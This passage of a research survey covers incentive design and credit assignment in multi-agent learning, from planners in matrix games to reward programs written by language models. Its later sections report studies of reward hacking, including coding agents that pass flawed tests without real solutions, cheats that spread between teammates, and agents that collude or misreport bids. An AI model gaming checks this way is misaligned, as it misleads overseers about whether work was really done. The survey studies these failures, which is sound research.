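Purely local rewards failed partly because a router rewarded only for its own links ignored overloaded links further away. The team reward covers those links but makes it hard to isolate each router's effect. Mixing the two rewards partly addresses both problems, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that inventory agents did better with a combination of their own cost and the system's.

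The mixtures improved the chance of convergence more clearly than the quality of the result. On the moderate network, the local reward for reachable links gave the lowest load on the busiest link, averaging 62% of capacity, compared with 64% to 73% for the mixtures. Mao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and with ten runs, a 20-percentage-point difference in convergence rate is a difference of only two runs.

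Unlike a difference reward, a fixed mixture changes the incentives, since a router may accept a small loss for the team in return for a larger local gain. Letting the local part fade removes this conflict by the end of training, but old experiences in the replay memory still carry rewards calculated with the earlier weights. Mao and colleagues found the results sensitive to the size of the memory and the speed of the fading, so they recommend the fixed mixture. They did not test difference rewards, which they describe as needing more computation.

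### Recent work on driving and language models

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address a different source of weak signals in cooperative driving. When cars adjust their controls many times a second, the traffic hardly changes from one step to the next, so good and bad actions earn almost the same reward. Their method combines a term based on changes in a team-wide potential with a term for each action's marginal effect.

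In 2026 several groups applied credit assignment to teams of language models that solve problems by exchanging messages. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses credits based on the Shapley value. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the method estimates these credits from a sample of possible groups of agents, then adds them to the team's reward and a reward for using tools well. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) aims to stop agents from free-riding on the others' work. It treats full Shapley values as too computationally demanding for long texts and looks for baselines that need less computation and often no extra generation.

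*The Trace Is the State* (2026) assigns credit to individual messages by replacing or removing them and estimating how the final result would have changed. This suits conversations because a program can save the text up to any message and continue differently from there, while a physical system would need a simulator. But a long conversation contains many messages to test, and each test may require generating the rest of the conversation again. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies this growing computation as the method's limitation.

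*From Reasoning to Agentic* also describes a method in which another language model reads the whole conversation and judges what each agent contributed. This avoids the replays, but an agent can influence the judgement through what it writes, so the proof that difference rewards preserve the team's incentives does not apply.

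## Can the incentives themselves be learned?

Most of the rewards discussed so far come from a formula that a person wrote, with at most a few numbers to tune, such as the SRDQN's β. Several research groups have had a program learn the rewards instead. This creates a problem with two levels. At the inner level, agents learn policies that earn them as much as possible under the current rewards. At the outer level, another learner adjusts those rewards to improve the result for the group. If φ stands for the settings of the reward rule, the outer learner's task is

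$$\max_{\phi}\; W(\theta^*(\phi)) - C(\phi), \qquad \theta_i^*(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta;\phi)$$

Here W is the team objective, C is the cost of the payments, J_i is agent i's total reward including payments, and θ* stands for the policies the agents end up with.

The obvious method is to train the agents fully under one rule, measure the team's result, and repeat with another rule. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues chose β this way, but a rule with thousands of settings would take far more training runs. The outer learner can avoid most of these runs by adjusting the rewards while the agents are still learning, but it then has to predict how a reward will change what they learn next.

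### Why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, use a game called Escape Room to show why incentives are hard to learn. In the two-player version, an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever and takes a penalty of 1. Selfish learners never get out. One agent could solve the problem by giving the other a reward of slightly more than 1 for pulling the lever, but an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering this. It learns from what happens within a game, and in the game where it gives the incentive, it sees only the loss to its own reward. The recipient's behaviour changes only after the recipient has updated its policy, usually over many games.

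A central designer has the same problem. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained one with standard reinforcement learning to set the payments in Escape Room. Only one of eight runs succeeded, and it used the same random seed used to tune the method.

### A planner that looks one learning step ahead

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) describes how a central planner can calculate the delayed effect of its incentives. After each round, the planner sees the players' actions and gives each player an extra reward or punishment. It tries to maximise V, the sum of the players' original rewards. Since V excludes the extra rewards and punishments, the planner can affect it only by changing what the players learn.

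The planner assumes that each player takes a small step in the direction that raises its own reward V_i plus the planner's payments to it, V_i^p:

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i\,\nabla_i\left(V_i + V_i^p\right)$$

Here θ_i is the player's policy parameter, ∇_i is the rate of change with respect to it, and η_i is the size of the step. After these steps, the group's total will be approximately

$$V + \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_i V$$

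The only part of this forecast that depends on the planner's settings φ is V_i^p. The planner therefore improves the forecast by changing φ by

$$\Delta\phi = \eta_p \sum_i \eta_i \left(\nabla_\phi \nabla_i V_i^p\right)^{\top} \nabla_i V$$

The last factor measures whether a change in player i's policy would help the group. The factor before it measures how strongly a change in the planner's settings would push the player in that direction.

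Suppose the players face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so it adds 2 to the total. If the planner can set only a bonus for cooperating, both factors are positive and the planner raises the bonus. Once the bonus exceeds 1, each player gains by cooperating.

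The planner has to act before the players settle on defection. In these experiments, a player's parameter has little effect on its behaviour when its probability of cooperating is close to 0 or 1, which shrinks both factors in the planner's update. The formula makes this update about 360 times smaller when the players cooperate 1% of the time than when they cooperate 25% of the time.

### Cooperation with the planner and after it

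Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on pairs of learners that started with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 games. The planner could give or take up to 3 per player. They then switched it off and let the learners play another 4,000 games. The table shows each player's payoffs and the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
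|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Payoff for cooperating alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Payoff for defecting alone | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Payoff if both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual cooperation without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The payoffs explain why cooperation survived in only one of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does, so the players went back to defecting.

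In the stag hunt, cooperating is better when the partner cooperates more than half the time. Learners that start out cooperating 25% of the time move towards defection, but the planner only has to bring them past 50%, after which their own payoffs keep them cooperating.

In Chicken, a player gains 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator but loses 1 by defecting against a defector, so defecting is better only when the partner cooperates more than two-thirds of the time. Once the planner is gone, one player has a reason to start defecting, and the other then does best to keep cooperating. The 53.8% is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and it might have fallen further in longer runs. The planner also raised the players' combined payoff less in this game. Without it, one player usually cooperated while the other defected, and their combined payoff was 5.44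 per game, compared with 5.995 with the planner.

### What the planner's payments cost

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, which by then required less incentive on average. Suppose an incentive of 1 is enough. When players cooperate 25% of the time, rewarding cooperation takes an average of 0.25 per player per game, while punishing defection takes 0.75. When they cooperate 99% of the time, the averages are 0.99 and 0.01. The incentives the planner handed out therefore shrank towards zero. But cooperation collapsed when Baumann and colleagues removed the threat of punishment.

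They also tested a revenue-neutral planner, which could only move reward from one player to the other, and a planner that estimated the players' values from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly. Each cell shows the probability of mutual cooperation, followed by the average size of the payments per round:

| Planner | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, exact values | 98.7%, 0.77 | 99.0%, 0.41 | 99.1%, 0.45 |
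| Revenue-neutral, exact values | 91.4%, 0.61 | 98.9%, 0.31 | 69.2%, 0.19 |
| Unrestricted, estimated values | 61.3%, 3.31 | 52.2%, 2.65 | 96.0%, 4.89 |

Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution works badly in the stag hunt because the most useful changes there are to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so. A transfer cannot do this for both players at once. However, a transfer rule can still make cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. If a lone defector had to transfer 1.5 to its partner, the partner would receive 1.5 for cooperating alone, which is more than the 1 from also defecting. The average of 69.2% and standard deviation of 45 points are what one would expect if seven of the ten runs succeeded and three failed completely, so the planner probably found a workable rule in most runs.

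The payments were much larger when the planner used estimates. In the stag hunt, they averaged 4.89 per round, although moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the two players' combined payoff by only 4. Outside small matrix games, a planner would usually have to rely on estimates.

### Larger games and the danger of paying too little

With exact values, Baumann and colleagues' planner also taught ten players to cooperate in a larger prisoner's dilemma. But when Yang, Wang and their co-authors extended the planner's rule to Escape Room, the calculations became numerically unstable. Their method, MetaGrad, lets the agents take a learning step, then measures the result in a new game. It calculates how the incentives affected that result by tracing their effect through the agents' updates.

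In a five-player Escape Room where two agents have to pull levers, MetaGrad reached a total reward of about 26 after subtracting payments, which is the best possible. The three agents who escape earn 30 in total, the two who pull the levers lose 2 between them, and the designer pays those two slightly more than 2.

MetaGrad also set taxes in a simulated economy, where the objective was productivity multiplied by equality. In one run, it quickly raised the score by taxing skilled agents heavily, which made incomes nearly equal. The agents then had less incentive to work, and productivity fell to its lowest point. MetaGrad later changed the tax rates, and productivity recovered. It optimized only one policy update ahead, which may be why it did not avoid the fall.

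Methods that improve the payments in small steps can also get stuck. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example with a leader and two followers. The leader earns 5 if one follower does what the leader wants and 6 if both do. The first follower needs a payment of 1 and the second needs 2. The leader's best choice is to pay only the first, which nets it 4. But if the leader starts by paying nothing, a small increase costs money without changing either follower's behaviour, so no small step improves the result.

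Wei and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, but only to a point where no small change improves the result. In their test, two robots on a grid preferred a goal worth 10, but the leader wanted them to choose alternatives worth 8. Payments always started at 2, but the leader's final score was 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94, depending on the starting policies. In the run that scored 0.07, the payments fell to 1.62 and 1.82. They rose to 3.23 and 4.36 in the run that scored 8.94, where the starting policies were already those the leader wanted.

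### Paying factories to use the more expensive supplier

*Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024) tests a learned manager in a small supply chain. Three factories buy parts from two suppliers, and each factory serves its own retailer. One supplier charges 2 per part but can make only 100 a day; the other charges 5 and can make 450. If all the factories order from the cheap supplier, parts arrive late. Half of each factory's reward depends on its own profit. The other half is a bonus that all three receive only if the whole chain ships at least 80% of its orders on time.

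Each simulated week, the manager shows every factory a payment rate for each supplier, then pays the factory in proportion to the rate and the size of its order. The manager's reward is the factories' total reward minus what it pays them. The manager and the factories learn with deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm for choosing quantities from a continuous range.

Without a manager, the same three learners scored 0.505 on average. With the manager, the average score before payments was 0.617, an increase of 22.2%. The payments added only about 0.008 per factory. The factories bought more from the expensive supplier, which lowered their profits, but the on-time bonus outweighed the loss. The results were less consistent with the manager, with a standard deviation of 0.079 over ten runs, compared with 0.025 without it.

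This manager learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which failed in Escape Room, but its task is easier in two ways. The factories see the rates before they order, so once they have learned to respond to the rates, a new rate can change their orders in the same game. The factories also earn something whatever the manager does, so the manager always gets some feedback. Yang, Wang and their co-authors give the second reason to explain why ordinary reinforcement learning did better at setting taxes than in Escape Room.

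The baseline shows that the manager is better than no intervention, but not that it is better than a fixed subsidy for the expensive supplier or a toll like Pigou's on the cheap one. Akatsuka and colleagues also note that they assumed naive learners and that cleverer agents might exploit the manager. For example, a factory could refuse to use the expensive supplier until the manager offered more.

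### Peer payments when the rewards change

Agents can also reward one another. In a 2020 method by Yang, Li and their co-authors, each agent learns how much reward to give the others for their actions by tracing the effect on its own future reward. Groups of two and three agents solved Escape Room this way. But when only one of two agents in a prisoner's dilemma could give rewards, it rewarded its partner for cooperating and defected itself.

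Such payments have to outweigh the gain from defecting. If every reward in a prisoner's dilemma becomes ten times larger, the dilemma is the same, but a payment that used to be large enough no longer is. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), an extended abstract at AAMAS, addresses this with DRIVE, a method in which the payments depend on differences between the agents' rewards.

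An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference. The first agent takes the lowest difference it receives and adds it to its reward. Each neighbour takes the lowest difference it has calculated and subtracts it from its own reward.

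Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. If the partner has received −3 every time, the difference is −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's reward falls from 0 to −3 and its partner's rises from −3 to 0. Cooperation is then better whatever the other agent does, yielding −1 instead of −3 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −2 against a defector. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the difference would be too.

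The full swap happens only when one agent keeps exploiting the other. If the agents normally cooperate and one defects once, its partner's average is still about −1. The difference is then −1, so the defector ends up with −1, the same as for cooperating, and the penalty for a single defection is close to zero.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in two kinds of grid game. In the Coin games, two or four agents can take coins that belong to others, and the owner loses more than the taker gains. In Harvest, twelve agents share apples, which stop growing if the agents pick too many. Each method ran 20 times with fixed rewards and with four schedules that changed the rewards during training. One schedule raised the rewards steadily to five times their original size, and another shrank them to less than 2% of it.

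When rewards were fixed, agents in the grid games cooperated most under DRIVE and under MATE, a method in which they exchange tokens of a fixed size. When the rewards changed, DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation under three of the four schedules. Under the fourth, which repeatedly brought the rewards close to zero, cooperation dipped and then recovered. MATE got worse in every case except Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and its agents sometimes cooperated less than agents with no incentives. The method of Yang, Li and their co-authors continued to work well only in the four-player Coin game. These competing methods kept settings chosen for the original rewards, so the tests show how much cooperation can be lost when the methods aren't retuned.

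DRIVE depends on honest participation. A lone defector that does not send its reward avoids the penalty and keeps its 0, which is better than the −1 from cooperating. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent that stays silent loses the benefits of the exchange, but in their own two-player example, the silent defector keeps the full gain. The exchange is therefore not incentive compatible. This doesn't matter when one trainer writes the code for every agent, but it would if separate firms controlled the agents.

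### Reward programs written by a language model

In Overcooked, Urgun and Gungor train a new team with every candidate reward, so their method does not have to predict how agents learn. This is practical because they test only eight candidates per kitchen. A language model writes each candidate as a program, using a description of the task, a list of the data that the simulator can report, and the results of earlier attempts. The program calculates an extra reward for each of the two cooks at every step, and the trainer adds it to the team reward of 20 for each soup delivered.

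Before training, the system checks that the program always gives the same output for the same input, keeps its rewards within limits and can handle missing data. If a program crashes, the language model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. The cooks then train for 21 iterations with a multi-agent version of PPO. The language model writes four programs, sees how they did and writes four more. These were the average team scores:

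| Kitchen | Team reward only | Best program, first generation | Best program, second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest relative gains came in the two kitchens where the cooks depend on each other most. In Forced Coordination they have to hand each other ingredients, and in Coordination Ring they can block each other in a circular corridor. The paper gives the Coordination Ring baseline as 0.15 deliveries per game, but this is probably a misprint for 0.65, which matches the score of 13 and the "nearly 12-fold" increase reported in the text.

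The comparison somewhat favours the language model. Each winning score is the best of several training runs, while the baseline score was not selected this way. The baseline cooks also received no reward for intermediate steps, so the results do not show whether the programs are better than shaping terms written by a person. The reported spread covers variation between test games, not between training runs.

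Urgun and Gungor also calculate three diagnostics and give them to the language model as feedback. The first measures unequal incentives. If S₁ and S₂ are the discounted totals of the two cooks' shaping rewards, the payoff imbalance is

$$\Delta = \frac{|S_1 - S_2|}{|S_1| + |S_2|}$$

Totals of 30 and 10 give an imbalance of 0.5. In Forced Coordination, the imbalance fell substantially between generations, which suggests the later programs guided both sides of the handover.

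Incentive alignment is the correlation between the two cooks' shaping rewards from step to step. It rose in the other three kitchens. A low or negative value can mean that the cooks' incentives conflict, but it can also come from taking turns. If one cook earns a reward for passing an onion and the other earns one two steps later for putting it in the pot, their rewards do not coincide even though both actions help the team.

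Action coupling measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It rose in all four kitchens. Two cooks stuck in a corridor might also have closely related actions, so a rise is a sign of better coordination only when the score rises too.

None of these diagnostics compares the shaping rewards with the team objective. A program that rewarded both cooks equally for walking in circles together could have no imbalance and perfect alignment. Choosing programs by team score protects against this. Urgun and Gungor did not test a second generation written without the diagnostics, so the diagnostics' contribution to the improvement is unknown.

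### What the methods need and what lasts

| Method | What it needs to know | Cost | Without the incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step planner | The players' policies and how they learn | 0.4 to 0.8 per round with exact values, 2.7 to 4.9 with estimates | Cooperation lasted fully only in the stag hunt |
| Supply-chain manager | What every factory observes and orders | About 0.008 per factory | Not tested |
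| DRIVE | Honest reports from neighbours | No outside money with two agents | Defection pays again in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Reward programs | The simulator's data and the team score | Eight training runs per kitchen | Tests counted only the team score |

Baumann and colleagues and the MetaGrad paper both suggest that a planner that cannot see the agents' policies can estimate them from their actions. *IQ-Flow* (2023) goes further by making no assumptions about the agents' policies or learning algorithms. It uses recorded data to estimate which actions a selfish agent and a cooperative agent would choose, then adjusts the incentives until the two choices match. It outperformed the leading earlier method in Escape Room and in a two-player version of Clean Up.

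A mediator that knows less about the agents may be unable to cap its total payments. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023), the mediator knows the game and a limit on each player's regret, which is how much more the player could have earned by sticking to the best single strategy. The limit may grow over time, but more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper proves that the mediator cannot always steer such players to a chosen equilibrium if its total payments have a fixed cap. A player could ignore the payments forever and lose no more than the cap, and a growing limit on regret eventually allows a loss of that size. Baumann and colleagues' stag hunters needed only temporary payments because they adjusted their policies in response to every payment.

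If agents keep learning after the payments stop, cooperation can last only if it is an equilibrium under their original rewards. The supply chain may meet this condition. Moving an order of 100 parts back to the cheap supplier would save a factory 300, which is worth 0.5 in its reward, the same as the on-time bonus. With a smaller order, the factory would lose more than it saved if the move pushed the chain below the 80% target. If the chain had spare capacity, the factory could move the order and keep the bonus. Switching the manager off would show which case applies.

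Agents that stop learning before the payments end keep their policies, even in a prisoner's dilemma. The SRDQN likewise plays without its correction after training. Urgun and Gungor's cooks also share the original team reward, so neither would have a private reason to stop cooperating if they kept learning without the extra rewards.

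## How do shaped rewards go wrong, and what guards against it?

Learning agents were already exploiting loopholes in shaped rewards in the 1990s. In a 1998 passage quoted by Klassen, Randløv and Alstrøm describe an agent that rode a bicycle. It received no penalty for riding away from its goal, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell reported another classic case in their 1999 paper on potential-based shaping. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells it, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

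### Small bonuses that never run out

Both learners had found a reward that they could collect repeatedly. In an example from Klassen's lecture, a cyclist is four steps from the goal. Each step has a reward of -1, except the last, which has a reward of 100, so riding straight there earns 97. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal except the last, which raises the total to 106. But a step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. After a little over 200 steps, it has earned more than it would by riding to the goal, and it can keep going.

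A learner that gives more weight to future rewards is more likely to get stuck in the loop. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51, and riding to the goal is worth about 103. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the goal about 106.

Subtracting 3 from the reward for each step back closes the loophole, because going forward and back then lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus. The bonus and the penalty together form a potential-based term whose potential rises by 3 with each step forward.

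Several agents can also exploit a loop together. If each cook in a shared kitchen earned a bonus for handing over an ingredient, two cooks could keep collecting it by passing the same onion back and forth.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what it was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy, the reward the designer actually wrote. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

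$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, a learner could move from π′ to π, improve its score and do worse at the real task.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true reward of 1. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one, although it may score the two equally.

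The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The first scores higher on the proxy, 1 to 0.9, but the second has the higher true value, 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when an agent can choose any mixture of actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not avoid this problem.

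For a single learner, this leaves few cases between safe and unsafe shaping. A potential-based term keeps the ranking of policies, but any term that changes the ranking must put at least one pair in the wrong order, unless it makes all policies score the same.

A hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, though. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no learner would come across. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues, also from 2022, in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

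*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to everyday use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some baseline policy, as average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. In a supply chain, the natural baseline is the firms' existing ordering rule. An excessive β that made a warehouse hold slightly too much stock would always be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but it would count as reward hacking under the later definition only if the chain paid more than it did under the existing rule.

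Early progress can hide the problem, because the true reward often rises at first and collapses later. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows this with a reward that combines a primary channel and one that is easier to satisfy. The true reward gives the primary channel nine-tenths of the weight. It rises while the learner improves at both, then falls towards 0.19 as the learner shifts to the easier channel, although the better action would earn 0.83. Agents whose rewards mix their own cost with the team's could drift in the same way, since an agent can usually learn to lower its own cost more easily.

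### Cheating that spreads through a team

The most detailed recent evidence comes from language models that write programs. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing automatic tests with known weaknesses. They used a stricter check, which did not affect the reward, to measure how many solutions were genuine. When the instructions described the weaknesses, the pass rate on the rewarded tests rose during training, while the rate of genuine solutions stayed near zero. Forbidding the models to exploit the weaknesses delayed and reduced the cheating but did not stop it.

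Hu and colleagues then gave other models examples of work by two of their trained models. These two came from an experiment in which models learned about the test system from documents rather than from their instructions. With ten examples from one of the two, 85% of the programs Claude Opus 4.7 wrote were confirmed hacks, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

A team's organisation can make cheating worse. Hu and colleagues found that a coordinating agent may send more tasks to the agents that cheat, even if it never cheats itself. Their high pass rates make them look like good workers.

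Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether seeing a cheat is enough to make agents cheat, without any training. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents built on six frontier models worked on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code failed. The honest choices were to submit correct code anyway or to report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test.

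In the team experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. These are some of the results, taken from several experiments:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat accepted at first, then reversed by an audit | 68% |
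| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, where it showed other agents how to pass the test. A designer who catches a cheat should therefore also remove it from anything other agents can read.

Team agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% did. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty file but not the sentence.

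Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had been empty). The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came before the cheat was accepted. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated after one unmarked cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning about the faulty test and to 2 with two warnings. In a related experiment where the file marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

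These rates come from an unusual situation in which no honest solution could pass. In most tasks an agent can earn its reward by doing the work, which makes cheating less attractive. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results best support the conclusion that the same model can behave very differently depending on what its teammates have done and how their work was graded.

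### A bonus that sets teammates against each other

A shaping term can cause failures when one agent can collect it at another's expense, even if the task has no loophole. Urgun and Gungor warn that badly specified rewards can lead agents to hoard resources or favour their own subtasks, which in Overcooked shows up as blocked corridors and missed handovers.

Suppose two cooks share a team reward of 20, and each also earns a bonus of 1 for every onion it puts in the pot. If both keep to their own onions, each places three. A cook can also grab the onions its partner was about to use, which gets in the way and lowers the team reward by 2. If both grab, each still ends up placing three. The totals, with the row cook's first, are these:

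| | Other keeps to its own | Other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to its own | 23, 23 | 18, 24 |
| Grab | 24, 18 | 19, 19 |

Grabbing is better for each cook whatever the other does, so the bonus has turned a game with no conflict into a prisoner's dilemma. Without the bonus, a cook that grabbed would lose 2 and gain nothing. Rewarding both cooks for every onion, whoever places it, would remove the conflict.

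### Agents that leave the work to others

A shared team reward avoids such contests but can encourage free-riding. Suppose four agents divide the team's reward equally, and one agent can make an effort that subtracts 3 from its own payoff and adds 8 to the team's reward. Its share of the 8 is only 2, so it does better by staying idle. If each agent received the full 8, as under a Groves transfer, the effort would be worthwhile.

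Agents can also be idle even when effort carries no penalty, because the credit assignment problem makes it hard to learn which work is useful. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem in older multi-agent systems and in teams of language models.

A larger share of the reward would fix the first kind of idleness but not the second, which needs a clearer signal. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses a form of difference reward to provide that signal. In tests where one model reasoned about a mathematics problem and another solved it, this often improved the pair's answers, but the gains varied by model and problem set. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists a training method that gives every agent the same team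 reward and does not directly address free-riding.

Before rewarding agents for being busy, a designer should check that idleness actually hurts the team. If one agent can finish the job alone, a second agent's effort doesn't improve the result. Rewarding both for being busy would repeat the soccer robot's problem, with agents that stay active without advancing the task.

### Agents that collude against the payer

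Incentive compatibility, as Ng and colleagues define it, covers only lies by a single agent, so mechanisms such as VCG do not protect the organiser against lies that two agents coordinate.

The shared depot from the section on mechanism design illustrates this. Firm B values the southern site at 3 and firm C values it at 4. Suppose firm A now values the northern site at 10. If all three firms report honestly, the depot goes north and firm A pays 7, the total value that B and C lose.

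If firms B and C each claim that the southern site is worth 11 to them, the south wins by 22 to 10. Neither firm pays anything, because the other's claim of 11 would have been enough for the south to win. Firm B gains 3 and firm C gains 4, but the organiser loses its payment of 7, and the depot goes to a site worth 7 to the group instead of 10.

Neither firm could profit by exaggerating alone. If only firm B exaggerated, it would pay 6 for a site worth 3 to it, and if only firm C did, it would pay 7 for a site worth 4. But once both exaggerate, neither can gain by returning to the truth, so the collusion is a Nash equilibrium, like joint hunting in the stag hunt. The loss from exaggerating alone would normally deter independent learners, but two that happened to explore high claims in the same rounds might settle on colluding without communicating.

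Groves transfers without the VCG fee are even easier to exploit. Each firm receives the total value the others report, so if firm B claims that the chosen site is worth 1,000 to it, firm C's transfer rises to at least 1,000. Firm C can raise firm B's transfer in the same way. This collusion doesn't work if the trainer reads the costs directly from a simulator.

### Lying to a mechanism that takes shortcuts

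Even a lone agent may gain by lying if the organiser cannot find the best outcome. VCG needs the outcome with the highest total value, and computing it can take too long when many traders bid every few minutes. Shao, Shimizu and colleagues study this problem in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025), using a double auction, where both buyers and sellers submit bids. The traders are households that generate, store and use electricity. The auction uses an approximation that guarantees at least a share α of the highest possible value.

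Suppose the best set of trades is worth 100 and the approximate method finds one worth 80. If the other traders bid honestly, VCG payments make a trader's profit rise by 1 whenever the true total rises by 1, so a trader whose false bid leads the method to the best trades gains 20. No such lie exists in exact VCG, because the mechanism already chooses the best outcome for the honest bids. This lie helps the group, but it also removes everyone else's reason to be honest, which depended on the other bids being true.

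Shao and colleagues bound the gain from lying by (1 − α)C, where C is the most that any one trader can add to the total. They then fine a trader as soon as the system detects a false bid. If the fine is Π and the system detects a lie with probability ρ, the expected gain from lying is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\,C - \rho\,\Pi$$

Honesty is therefore the better choice when

$$\Pi > \frac{(1-\alpha)\,C}{\rho}$$

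If α is 0.8 and C is 10, a fine above 2 is enough when the system catches every lie, but it must be above 4 when the system catches only half. Unlike threats of later punishment, the scheme also works on traders that take part once and leave, because the fine arrives in the same round as the lie.

The bound on the gain does not hold for every approximate method. In the example where the total rose from 80 to 100, the trader gained 20 even if its own trades were worth no more than 10, though the bound would be at most 2. The bound requires the method's errors to be spread across the traders, so that one small bid cannot rearrange everybody's trades. Otherwise the gain can reach (1 − α) times the value of the whole market, and the fine has to be larger too.

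To test the rule on learners, Shao and colleagues trained 12 bidders with PPO in a simulated electricity market. The simulation computed the best trades and scaled them back to the chosen α, which spreads the loss as the formula assumes. With a fixed fine, more than 90% of the behaviour was truthful when α was 0.8 or higher. At 0.6 or lower, the bidders consistently learned to misreport. The change came at about 0.7, where results varied widely between training runs.

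In a case near that boundary, the bidders kept lying when the fine was halved, and learned honesty quickly and reliably when it was doubled. The smallest fine that worked fell almost linearly as α rose, as the formula predicts. There is less evidence on detection, because the baseline assumed that the system catches every lie. The four sets of experiments varied the method's accuracy, the fine and the learning settings, but gave no separate results for lower detection rates.

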